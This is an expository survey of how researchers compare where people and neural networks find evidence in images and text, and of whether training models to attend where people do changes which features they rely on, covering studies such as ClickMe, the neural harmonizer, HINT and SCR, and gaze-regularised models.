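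An intervention that confirms a mismatch is strong evidence that the model and people use different information. Randomising the colours showed that the digit classifier depended on the square, which a person would have ignored. Confirming a match proves less, because a model can use the same words as people and misinterpret them. This happened in the other 25 errors that Kou and colleagues could explain, where the model had attended to the right words. When asked for a program to compute the "bell number", a count of the ways to divide a set into groups, CodeGen gave high importance to "bell" but wrote code for the factorial. Replacing "bell" would have changed the program, so the word was important to both the model and the programmers, even though the model misinterpreted it.

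## Whether people and models use the same features at the same place

The fourth premise is that if a person and a model attend to the same place, they use the same feature there in the same way. A cat's outline, fur, colours and face all occupy nearly the same part of a photo. If a person recognises the cat by its outline and a model recognises it by its fur, their attention maps can still be identical. Deleting the cat wouldn't reveal the difference, because it would remove both the outline and the fur.

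Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture by giving one object the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the images to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For the network ResNet-50, the figure was 22.1 per cent. The network's preference for texture came largely from its training photos. A network of the same design trained on photos repainted in the styles of random paintings chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

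However, the experiment did not keep the features in one place. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the editing spread the elephant skin over the background too, so the networks had much more texture than shape to use. People also answered by clicking icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have made them rely more on shape.

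The same problem arises in text. Suppose a model rates reviews by adding up a score for each word: +2 for "good", −2 for "dull" and −3 for "not". The score for "not" is negative because unhappy reviewers in the training data used the word more often. The model subtracts three points wherever "not" appears, whereas a person reads it as negating the next word.

| Phrase | Person's reading | Model's score | Model's answer |
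|---|---|---|---|
| good | Positive | +2 | Positive |
| not good | Negative | −1 | Negative |
| dull | Negative | −2 | Negative |
| not dull | Positive | −5 | Negative |

For "not good", a person and a model could both attend mostly to "not", and both would change their answer if someone deleted it. Attention and erasure would therefore suggest that the model reads the phrase as a person does. The difference appears only when "dull" replaces "good" after "not".

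Maps show a difference when the model and people use features in different places. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) mentions a network that learned to recognise horses by a watermark on the horse photos in its image database. A faithful map would highlight the watermark, which a person would not use to recognise a horse.

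### Two games that record where people find the evidence

The largest comparison of where people and networks find evidence for an object relies on two online games. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, Clicktionary. One player sees a photo and marks the parts that should help a partner, who sees only those parts and types the object's name. Teams score higher when they reveal less of the photo. Each new patch must lie next to the last one, so that players can't draw a shape as a hint.

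Players largely agreed on what to reveal. In the first round, which had 46 players, the average maps from two random halves of the group had a rank correlation of 0.88. The maps had little to do with what catches the eye, correlating at only 0.14 with maps of where people moved a mouse while viewing photos without a task. Agreement with the network VGG16 depended on how the researchers mapped its evidence. Agreement was 0.33 when they passed the network's score back through its layers, and 0.03 when they measured how sensitive the output was to each pixel.

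Clicktionary needed two players at once, which limited it to a few hundred photos. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the second player with a network in a new game called ClickMe. Players saw the object's name, painted the parts most informative for recognising it, and earned points if the network recognised the object within seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photos.

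When the researchers put the Clicktionary photos into ClickMe, the two games gave strongly correlated maps, which is evidence that ClickMe players marked what helps a person instead of learning what helps a network. The researchers also gave 120 new people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden photo showed an animal. When they revealed parts in the order of the ClickMe maps, people reached their best performance once 40 per cent of the marked area was visible, about 6 per cent of the whole photo. People needed the full photo to reach that level when the parts were chosen by what catches the eye. The ClickMe maps therefore mark parts that are sufficient for people, and so support the first premise better here than most gaze records do.

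### Where 84 networks find the evidence

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses both sets of maps to compare people with 84 image classifiers. The researchers distinguish where an observer finds the important features from how the observer uses them to decide. To compare where people and networks find these features, they made a saliency map for each network and photo from the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, and correlated it with the average human map of the same photo. They then divided the correlation by the human ceiling of 0.66, which is the correlation between the average maps of two halves of the players.

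DenseNet121 agreed most with people, reaching 38 per cent of the ceiling, a correlation of about 0.25. Among the more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent, reached only 22 per cent of the ceiling, the same as BagNet-33, which processes a photo only as separate small patches and classified 63 per cent of photos correctly. People marked faces on animals and working parts on tools, such as the blade of a spade, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

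Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all the ClickMe maps, which has a centre bias and is the same for every photo. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average. The other 42 networks' saliency maps were no closer to people's than a map that doesn't depend on the photo.

Part of the low agreement may come from the gradient maps. The method that gave VGG16 a correlation of 0.03 in the Clicktionary study also uses gradients, and gradient maps of transformers contain the rectangular patches that Bang and colleagues noticed. Fel and colleagues found the same decline in agreement after shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so fine-grained noise does not explain the decline. They did not repeat the comparison for all 84 networks with a different kind of map.

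### How people and networks use the revealed parts

To study the "how" part, Fel and colleagues asked 199 people to tell animals from vehicles in the 200 photos that Clicktionary players had marked. They turned the photos grey and showed only a connected region around the most important pixels. This region covered from 1 to 100 per cent of the marked area. Participants saw each photo once, for 400 milliseconds, and had just over half a second to respond. The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted as "animal" if the network's top category was an animal.

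Each observer's result is a curve of accuracy against the share of the marked area that was visible. Fel and colleagues divided each curve by the observer's accuracy on intact photos to compare how quickly accuracy rose as more of the area became visible. BagNet-33 had the most human-like curve of the ordinary networks, and more accurate networks tended to match people less well. An ordinary vision transformer, for instance, needed more of the marked area than people did.

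This experiment allows a rough test of the fourth premise, because each network has one score for how closely it matches people in where it finds evidence and another for how closely it matches them in how it uses that evidence. Across networks, the match with people in the masking test had a rank correlation of 0.51 with agreement on the ClickMe maps. Its correlation with agreement on the Clicktionary maps was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, even though those maps came from the same photos as the masking test. Networks that found evidence in the same places as people were at best somewhat more likely to use it at the same rate.

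Even a perfect match between the curves would not resolve the cat problem. The masking test varies how much of an animal is visible, but each revealed patch contains both outline and fur. A person and a model could therefore need to see the same area but use different features in it.

The result of a comparison can also depend on which parts of an image are revealed. Ullman and others cropped photos until people could barely recognise the object, then cropped slightly further. The share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71, but networks shown the same crops lost only 0.14. Ullman and others concluded that networks lacked something critical to human recognition. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) let a network choose its own smallest recognisable crops, and its drop was 0.99. Networks could be just as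 sensitive as people to a small loss, but on different crops.

Fel and colleagues revealed the parts of each photo that people had marked. A network that relies on other parts would need more of the photo revealed, even if it combined its evidence the same way people do. The "how" score therefore partly measures "where" a network finds its evidence. A fairer test would also show both people and networks the regions that matter most to each network.

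### Training a network on where people look for evidence

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to agree with the ClickMe maps, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. For each photo $x$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_k \theta_k^2$$

$g$ is the network's gradient map of the photo, and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, so that the network can learn the general region without copying imprecise clicks pixel by pixel. $z$ rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong answers, and the last term keeps the network's settings $\theta_k$ small. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part counts.

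For example, a map with the values 0, 0, 1 and 3 becomes 0, 0, 0 and 1.63, and so does a map with the values 0, 0, 10 and 30. Training therefore compares only the places that stand out in each map and ignores the overall size of the gradients. For photos without a ClickMe map, the first term drops out.

The harmonizer raised a vision transformer's agreement from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent of the human ceiling and improved its accuracy on ImageNet by about 4 per cent. Agreement also rose for the three other networks trained with it. The harmonized networks, above all the transformer, also came closer to people in the masking test, which was not part of their training. By this measure, training networks to rely on the same places as people also made their use of the information there more like people's.

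But the masks came from the same kind of human map that the networks had learned to match. A network that has learned to rely on faces will do better when a mask reveals a face first, whichever features of the face it uses. The improvement therefore shows that training changed the network's behaviour as well as its explanation, but not that the network now recognises a dog's face by the features a person would use.

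Fel and colleagues also compared the transformer's attention rollout with the ClickMe maps before and after this training. The correlation was 0.393 before and 0.38 after. They conclude that the harmonizer changed how the network integrates information into decisions, not how it allocates attention. Rollout ignores the values that attention averages, so it may have missed part of the change. Still, a researcher who looked only at these attention maps would have concluded that training had made the network no more human, even though its behaviour in the masking test had clearly become more human.

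### Whether better networks have become less human

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of newer networks, 111 of which classified photos about as accurately as people. Agreement with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to a ResNet trained to resist images altered to fool it, which captured about half the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues think the best networks now use features such as background textures and statistics of the whole image.

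The method may partly explain the peak. Training a network to resist small changes to pixels directly changes its gradients, and the researchers made their maps from gradients. But they found a similar peak in data that don't involve gradient maps. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, they became better at predicting the activity of neurons in a part of the monkey brain that supports object recognition. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted it less well. EVA-02 classified photos better than people did, but it predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from four years earlier.

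Predicting people's brain activity is different from matching where they look. In Christian and colleagues' four captioning models, agreement with gaze depended most on the type of decoder, while how well the attention weights predicted brain activity depended most on the type of image encoder.

Newer networks look more human than older ones when researchers alter the features themselves. Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in 800 photos and compared how much accuracy 20 people and a range of networks lost. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the photo into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy without texture and 83 per cent after the 3-by-3 shuffle, but only 28 per cent after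 the 6-by-6 shuffle. The 6-by-6 shuffle also hurt people most, though they kept 76 per cent. After the same shuffle, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 per cent, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer design, kept 65 per cent. Models trained on images together with text came closest to people overall.

The two findings are compatible. A network can use more of the background than people do, which lowers its agreement with ClickMe maps, and still depend on the shapes of parts about as much as people do. The ClickMe comparison is still used, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which calls the result a measure of "feature alignment". The comparison covers only the location of features, so neither a high nor a low score shows which features the network uses.

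### Faces with controlled shape and texture

To find out which features an observer uses, a researcher needs images in which every feature is known. Daube and colleagues made such images with a program that generates realistic faces from separate settings for three-dimensional shape and surface texture. Fourteen people saw six random faces at a time, picked the one most like a particular coworker, and rated how similar it was. Each person did this 1,800 times, using their memory of four coworkers' faces.

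Daube and colleagues trained five networks on about three million generated faces. One learned to place pictures of the same person close together. Two learned to classify identities, and one of these also learned to classify traits such as age and sex. The other two were autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from it. The "view-invariant" autoencoder had to reconstruct the face from the front, whatever the angle of the input. The researchers then used a linear formula to predict each participant's ratings from each network's compressed description of the faces. They fitted the formula on some trials and tested it on others.

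A good prediction could still rest on different features. They therefore measured how much information about the ratings the network shared with the known shape settings. Let $H$ be a person's ratings, $S$ the ratings predicted from shape, and $N$ the ratings predicted from the network. The mutual information $I(H;S)$ measures how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $H$. The analysis splits it, and the corresponding quantity for the network, into a shared and a separate part:

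$$I(H;S) = R + U_S, \qquad I(H;N) = R + U_N$$

$R$ is the information that shape and the network both provide about the same ratings, and $U_S$ and $U_N$ are what each provides alone. $I(H;N)$ and $R$ rose together, although a network that predicted the ratings from something unrelated to shape could have had a large $I(H;N)$ and a small $R$. The view-invariant autoencoder predicted people's ratings best, followed by the ordinary autoencoder, and these two networks shared the most information with face shape. Texture settings could not predict people's ratings.

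A far simpler model with no neural network nearly matched them. It summarised the pixels of each image by 512 common patterns of variation. Only the two autoencoders predicted the ratings better, and the ordinary one did so only narrowly. The simple model appeared to use much the same shape features.

Daube and colleagues then used reverse correlation, which works back from an observer's answers to the features behind them. They calculated how much each setting of the face program changed as the ratings went up. If faces with a wider jaw got higher ratings for a certain colleague, for example, the reconstructed face would have a wider jaw. They did this for each person's ratings and each model's predictions, then compared the reconstructed faces. The faces from the view-invariant autoencoder were the most like those from people's ratings, and the pixel model's faces had larger errors than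 those from any of the five networks.

The clearest difference came from conditions that were not used to fit the formulas. Twelve new people identified the colleagues from faces turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. The view-invariant autoencoder's choices were closest to people's in most conditions. The pixel model did badly on turned faces, because turning a head changes nearly every pixel. On aged faces, though, it was slightly closer to people than either autoencoder. A researcher who tested only the original faces might have concluded that people compare pixel patterns.

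Daube and colleagues fitted the final step of every model to human ratings, after attempts to get predictions without such fitting had failed. Because of this fitting, the result shows only that an autoencoder's compressed description contains the shape information that people use, not that the network relies on this information in its own task.

### A joint test of place and feature

To test the fourth premise directly, researchers would have to change one feature, leave it in the same place, and compare how the change affects people's answers and the model's own answers. No formula fitted to human data should stand between the model and its answer. For the cat photos, the test could go as follows:

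1. Select photos where the human and model maps both peak on the cat, and confirm that hiding the cat changes both people's and the model's answers.
2. Make one version that smooths away the fur but keeps the outline, and another that distorts the outline within the area the cat already covers but keeps the fur. Add a version with an equally large change to the background.
3. Show all versions to the model. Show each person only one version of each photo, as Burgert and colleagues did, so that nobody recognises an altered cat from the original.
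4. For each feature $f$, calculate the drop $\Delta_f$ in the share of "cat" answers, separately for people and for the model.
5. Compare the drops with those between two halves of the human group, then repeat the test under new conditions, such as other viewpoints.

These invented results show the percentage of "cat" answers over 100 photos. Suppose that both models' attention maps match people's equally well.

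| Version of the photo | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| Cat hidden | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Fur smoothed away, outline kept | 90 | 88 | 30 |
| Outline distorted, fur kept | 35 | 40 | 90 |
| Background changed | 95 | 94 | 94 |

Attention maps and the erasure test would not distinguish the two models, but altering the cat's features does. Removing the fur lowers "cat" answers by 6 points for people, 7 for model A and 65 for model B. Distorting the outline lowers them by 61, 55 and 5 points respectively. Model B attends to the cat, and its answers depend on it, but it recognises the cat mostly by its fur, whereas people and model A rely mostly on the outline.

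Model A and people can have similar averages even if they work differently. Suppose the distorted outline changes most people's answer on 60 of 100 photos and model A's answer on 55. If the two sets of photos were unrelated, they would still have about 33 in common, since 0.60 × 0.55 is 0.33. An overlap near 55 would be much better evidence that people and the model depend on the same details of the outline. This is why Daube and colleagues measured shared information about the same ratings.

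A small drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores the altered feature. The outline and the fur may each be enough to identify a cat, so a further version should alter both. Removing a feature also tests something different from replacing it with a misleading one. Burgert and colleagues argue that a model may follow elephant skin over a cat's outline because the skin is more conspicuous, yet still do well on ordinary photos without texture. Their experiment comes close to the joint test, but shuffling pieces of a photo moves features around, so only the changes to texture and colour kept everything in place.

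The equivalent test in text keeps "not" in the same position and changes the word it applies to. A model that treats "not" as a sign of negative sentiment would classify "not good" correctly but "not dull" incorrectly.

### What can go wrong in the comparison

People and models should be tested under the same conditions, but it is not obvious what those are. A person who sees a photo for 200 milliseconds has no time to look around it, while a network always processes every pixel. Networks also respond to a wider range of fine and coarse detail than people do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that filtering images to the range people are sensitive to makes networks' behaviour more human-like. If smoothing a cat's fur removes detail that people could hardly see, the model's performance may drop more than theirs because its input was sharper,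 not because it recognises cats differently.

The choice of photos can also favour either people or models. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly photos that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and Geirhos and colleagues used only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised. The photos that people classify most confidently might give different results, so a joint test could take half its photos from those and half from the ones the model classifies most confidently.

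A test must also be able to show that people and the model use different features. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states that data fitting a claim are poor evidence if the method was unlikely to expose a flaw in the claim. If the edit to the fur is so slight that nobody's answer changes, people and the model will agree perfectly, but the researcher will learn nothing about whether they use the same features. The original faces in Daube and colleagues' study were too easy a test for the pixel model, whose flaw showed only with the turned faces.

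Funke and colleagues give an example of how a wrong explanation of a model's behaviour can pass several tests. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether the main contour in a line drawing was closed or open, with other lines added as distractors. People are thought to do this by following the contour as a whole. The network got 99.95 per cent right, compared with 88 per cent for people, and it still did well when the contour had more corners or the distractors were removed. But it fell to near chance on some drawings with a different line width or colour.

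The researchers then trained a BagNet, which can only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so cannot follow a contour all the way around. It still classified almost 90 per cent of the drawings correctly. It relied on lines that ended beside a short edge, which indicated an open figure because the distracting lines in the training drawings had only long edges. The ResNet did not seem to depend on this cue, since it still succeeded on drawings where the cue led the BagNet to wrong answers. The ResNet might therefore use the same method as people, or it might use another local shortcut. The researchers also note that a model can fail on unfamiliar drawings even if its underlying ability is similar to that of people.

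Few people would have thought to alter the short edge. Researchers tend to vary features that people have names for, such as outline and fur, so a model could pass every version of the joint test and still depend on a feature nobody changed. Reverse correlation on randomly varied images reduces this risk because the researcher doesn't have to guess the feature, but it can recover only features that vary across the images.

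## Training models to attend where people do

Researchers can train a model to attend where people do, rather than only compare its attention with theirs. If a human-like attention map reflects human-like use of information, a model trained this way should rely more on the evidence people rely on and do better when a shortcut from its training data stops working. Many such models score better, but it is difficult to show that the human maps were the reason.

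### Penalties on attention and on sensitivity

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. To bring in human attention, researchers add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, D(m, h)$$

Here $m$ is the model's map of an input, $h$ is the human map of the same input, and $D$ is a distance between them, such as KL divergence. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much matching the human map counts compared with the task. Researchers need human maps only during training, so the finished model works on new inputs without them.

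A great deal depends on what $m$ contains. If it holds attention weights, the penalty changes how the model spreads its weights, but does not check how much the answer depends on them. If it holds gradients, the penalty acts on how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each region, which is closer to importance. The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues trains gradients, and so do HINT and SCR, two methods for visual question answering. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, define the sensitivity of an answer $a$ to a region $v_i$ as

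$$S(a, v_i) = \big(\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid I, Q)\big)^{T} \mathbf{1}$$

where $I$ is the image and $Q$ the question. The model receives each region as a list of numbers, so the gradient holds a separate rate of change for each number, and multiplying by a list of ones adds up these rates. Positive and negative rates can cancel, so a region with rates of +3 and −3 has a sensitivity of 0 even though the answer depends on it.

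HINT compares regions in pairs and penalises the model for ranking them differently from people. If people marked the racket as more important than the crowd, but the answer "tennis" was more sensitive to the crowd, HINT would add a penalty. SCR only divides regions into influential and non-influential ones. It penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It also adds a penalty if the region that most influences the correct answer influences wrong answers even more.

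### Human, reversed and random cues

Models for visual question answering often guess from the question alone. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this because the usual answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. For example, if the answer to most training questions about sport were "tennis", a model could learn to say "tennis" without using the image, and would then fail on a test set where most answers were "skiing". HINT and SCR raised the test accuracy of a standard model by 8 to 9 percentage points, apparently by making it use the image.

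Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with wrong cues. To reverse the cues, they replaced each human importance score with 1 minus that score, so training favoured regions that people had ignored. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is a related dataset in which the usual answers stay the same.

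| Training | VQA-CPv2, training set | VQA-CPv2, test set | VQAv2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, reversed cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, redrawn random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, reversed cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
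| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, redrawn random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Training models to look in the wrong places improved their test accuracy on VQA-CPv2 about as much as training them to look in the right ones. For each method, accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points between kinds of cue, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

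Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the extra penalty disrupts what the model has learned about the usual answer to each type of question. Accuracy then falls on the training set, where those answers are common, and rises on a test set where they are not. On VQAv2, the same disruption only lowers accuracy.

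They tested this account with a penalty that involves no image regions at all. It trains the model towards a score of zero for every possible answer, right or wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(P, y) + \mathrm{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0})$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far the model's scores $P$ are from a target. In the first term, the target $y$ is the correct answer. If the model gives that answer a score of $p$, the two terms contribute $-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so the loss discourages confidence even in correct answers. Applying the second term to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data was enough to reach 48.9 per cent on the test set.

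Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a model that truly used the image would improve on both the training and the test set. This argument is less convincing, because a model that stopped guessing would start missing the training questions it had been guessing correctly. The gain from cues to random regions is much better evidence, since better use of the image can't explain it.

The human cues did have some effect on the models. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had improper grounding, meaning that the region it was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant ones:

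$$\%\mathrm{CPIG} = \frac{N_{\text{correct answer, improper grounding}}}{N_{\text{correct answer}}} \times 100\%$$

Even with human cues, 70.24 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 80.22 per cent of SCR's lacked proper grounding. The rates were higher with the other cues, so human cues did move sensitivity in the intended direction. They may also have changed which questions HINT got right. The HINT model trained on human cues had the same result, right or wrong, as each model trained on wrong cues on 90 to 92 per cent of test questions, while the models trained on wrong cues matched one another on 94 to 97 per cent.

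### Replies to the negative result

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) replies that the experiments used faulty image data. The information a model receives about a region often differs from what the region shows. If the model receives the features of a frying pan for the region showing the racket, training it to rely on that region won't help it answer "tennis", and a correct cue may do no better than a random one. Reich and Schultz found the methods much more effective once they corrected the evaluation conditions.

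A second reply is that, as Reich and Schultz argue in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), models can use shortcuts even on test sets designed to expose them, which has obscured the relation between accuracy and use of the image. For example, the penalty without cues raised test accuracy without teaching the model anything about where to look.

These replies defend the aim of training models on relevant regions and explain why good cues might have looked useless. They do not support the original explanation of the gains from HINT and SCR, because random cues produced the same gains from the same faulty data.

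*VisFIS* (2022) describes a more direct way to use human maps. One of its training terms replaces the features that people marked as unimportant and requires the model to give the correct answer from what remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \mathrm{CrossEnt}\big(f_\theta(x_e), y\big)$$

Here $x_e$ is the altered input and $f_\theta$ is the model. This term trains the model's answer instead of a map, and its baseline keeps random features in place of the human ones. It can train a model to answer from the marked regions alone. But when given the full image, the model could still rely on a shortcut in the unmarked regions.

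### Fixations and a vision transformer

Recent methods often change the maps far more than HINT and SCR did, but few of their evaluations include both training on wrong maps and an erasure test.

| Model and training target | Change in match with the target | Comparison with other maps | Erasure test | Task result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, human fixations | Higher on five scores | Shuffled between photos | No | Accuracy unchanged |
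| Image classifiers, object outlines | Overlap of 34–81%, against 2–13% | Regions suggested by CLIP | Yes | Accuracy of 88.7%, against 87.5% |
| Video description, recorded gaze | Overlap from 42 to 68% | No shuffled gaze | No | Score from 0.653 to 0.751 |
| Robot control, predicted gaze | Overlap from 19 to 51% | Uniform maps and a weaker gaze predictor | No | Success from 85.9 to 95.5% |

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies photos, on human attention maps of 10,000 photos. The maps came from mouse-based records, which approximate eye tracking. The loss had two parts:

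$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(c, c_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{attention rollout}, \text{human map})$$

The vector $c$ is the model's final summary of the photo, which its last layer uses to pick a category, and $c_0$ is the original model's summary. The first part is the mean squared error between them, which keeps the new summary close to the old one. Knights let only the attention layers change, about a third of the model's parameters.

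The trained model matched human attention more closely than both the original model and a control trained on shuffled maps, so it had learned something about where people look in particular photos. Its accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photos, distorted photos and photos of objects from unusual viewpoints. Knights concludes that human-like attention does not worsen performance.

However, the loss largely guarantees that result. Knights froze the last layer and penalised changes to the summary it receives, and the same summary always produces the same category. The experiment shows that attention rollout can become more human-like while the model's answers hardly change. It is not evidence that the model now uses different parts of the photo. Testing that would require hiding those parts.

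The attention maps also changed only slightly. Their entropy fell from 15.42 to 15.38 bits, compared with 14.99 for people. In terms of area, the model's attention effectively covered about 87 per cent of the image before training and 85 per cent afterwards, while people's covered about 65 per cent.

Knights argues that the model did not merely copy the human maps, because it also acquired a preference for small objects that the loss did not specify. The original model had slightly favoured large ones. But people's maps contain the preference for small objects, so a model that copied them would acquire it too, and copying can reverse an existing preference. Knights takes the reversal as a sign of "genuine representational change", yet the loss specifically discouraged change in the final representation.

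### Object outlines and a removal test

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did test importance. The target was the outline of the relevant object, taken from segmentation masks, which label the object's pixels. For each image, the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM map inside the outline ($\alpha$) and outside it ($\beta$), and added $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$ to the loss. A map that averages 0.6 on a cat and 0.2 elsewhere would add $-0.4\lambda$, so training favours it over one that is brighter on the background.

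The researchers trained six kinds of image classifier on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, using either outlines or rougher regions suggested by CLIP as targets. They then deleted pixels in the order given by each model's map and tracked the model's confidence. Confidence fell faster in the models trained on outlines, with the area under the confidence curve 39 per cent lower. When the researchers instead restored pixels to a blank image, the area was 35 per cent higher for these models.

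The maps had evidently become better at identifying the pixels the models relied on. This does not show that the models relied more on the objects, because the researchers deleted different pixels for different models. Maps from the comparison models often highlighted the edges of the image, and deleting background probably hurts most classifiers less than deleting the object, so both sets of models might have depended equally on the object. To find out, researchers would have to delete the same outlined object for both sets.

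More than half of the accuracy gain from attention training seems not to need accurate maps, although this estimate combines figures from different runs. Averaged over the 18 combinations of classifier and dataset, accuracy was 88.7 per cent for models trained with outlines and 87.5 per cent for those trained with the CLIP regions, even though the maps from the CLIP-region models barely overlapped the objects. In a separate comparison, classifiers with no attention training averaged 85.6 per cent. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is the quality of the attention, not task performance.

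### Gaze in video and robot models

Training on gaze has produced larger gains in tasks where a person or robot handles objects. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained five vision-language models to describe what someone wearing a camera was doing, or would do within two seconds. They scored each description by its similarity in meaning to a reference text. Training on the wearer's gaze raised the score for OpenFlamingo's predictions from 0.653 to 0.751.

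The method added attention layers to the model, so Pani and Yang checked whether the layers alone explained the gain. Adding layers without gaze gave a score of 0.670, and setting the weight of the gaze term to zero gave 0.632. The gaze term therefore made a difference, but without a comparison to shuffled gaze, it is unclear how much of the gain came from looking at the right objects. The form of the target also mattered. Gaze from single frames gave no gain, scoring 0.621 with small spots and 0.651 with larger ones, while gaze combined over 200 milliseconds scored 0.751.

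The correct gaze might help because it could show the model, during training, which objects the reference descriptions would mention. An AI model, GPT-4V, wrote those descriptions with instructions to capture objects and actions, and 74 per cent of a sample precisely matched what the wearer was looking at. A map that marked the mentioned objects might work equally well.

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) applied the idea to models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Most of the gaze data came from a network that predicts where people would look. On ten simulated tasks with bowls in different places, average success rose from 85.9 to 95.5 per cent. About half of this gain came from one task, picking up a bowl next to a plate, where success rose from 50 to 100 per cent.

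They also trained the model on two other targets. With a uniform map, success fell to 57.1 per cent, but this is a weak control because it trains the model not to select anything. Maps from DeepGaze, which predicts gaze from single images, are a better control because they also concentrate on likely places to look. Training on these maps gave 86.3 per cent success, hardly more than training without gaze. The gain therefore depended on which places the maps marked. To show that it depended specifically on human gaze, the researchers would also need to test a target that marks the bowl and its destination without using gaze data.

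Models did best with a weak penalty for departing from human gaze. Across four sets of tasks, average success was 82.0 per cent without gaze training, 90.8 with the weak penalty, 82.2 with one ten times as strong and 41.6 with one ten thousand times as strong. Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works best as loose guidance. A very strong penalty also leaves the model less room to learn the task, so the 41.6 per cent figure is not evidence that human-like attention is itself harmful.

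### Rationales in text

Training on the words people mark has had less consistent results. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the last-layer attention of four small language models to match human rationales, using 14 versions of six datasets with three runs each. Average performance improved on 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The total, 27 of 56 combinations, is about what chance would give, and only about ten of the improvements were consistent across runs.

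The most promising case was BERT's detection of arguments in sentences. Training on rationales raised its F1 score by 14 per cent on new topics but only 1 per cent on familiar ones, as would be expected if rationales steered the model away from words tied to a topic. But the other three models did not improve on new topics.

Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relation between how much a rationale helped and how sufficient it was on its own for the model's prediction. They had expected the most sufficient rationales to help most, but in some models, accuracy was higher on texts where removing the words outside the rationale reduced confidence most. Sufficiency seems to depend on how the rationale interacts with the rest of the text, so it is a poor guide to which rationales are worth training on.

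*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) examines whether such training changes which words a model relies on, or only the explanation it targets. It finds that earlier work overstated the link between training on human rationales and reliance on the words people marked. Other explanation methods showed a meaningful change only when training forced the penalty for departing from the rationales to a low level. Models that then relied heavily on the marked words did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data.

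### Why a trained match is weaker evidence

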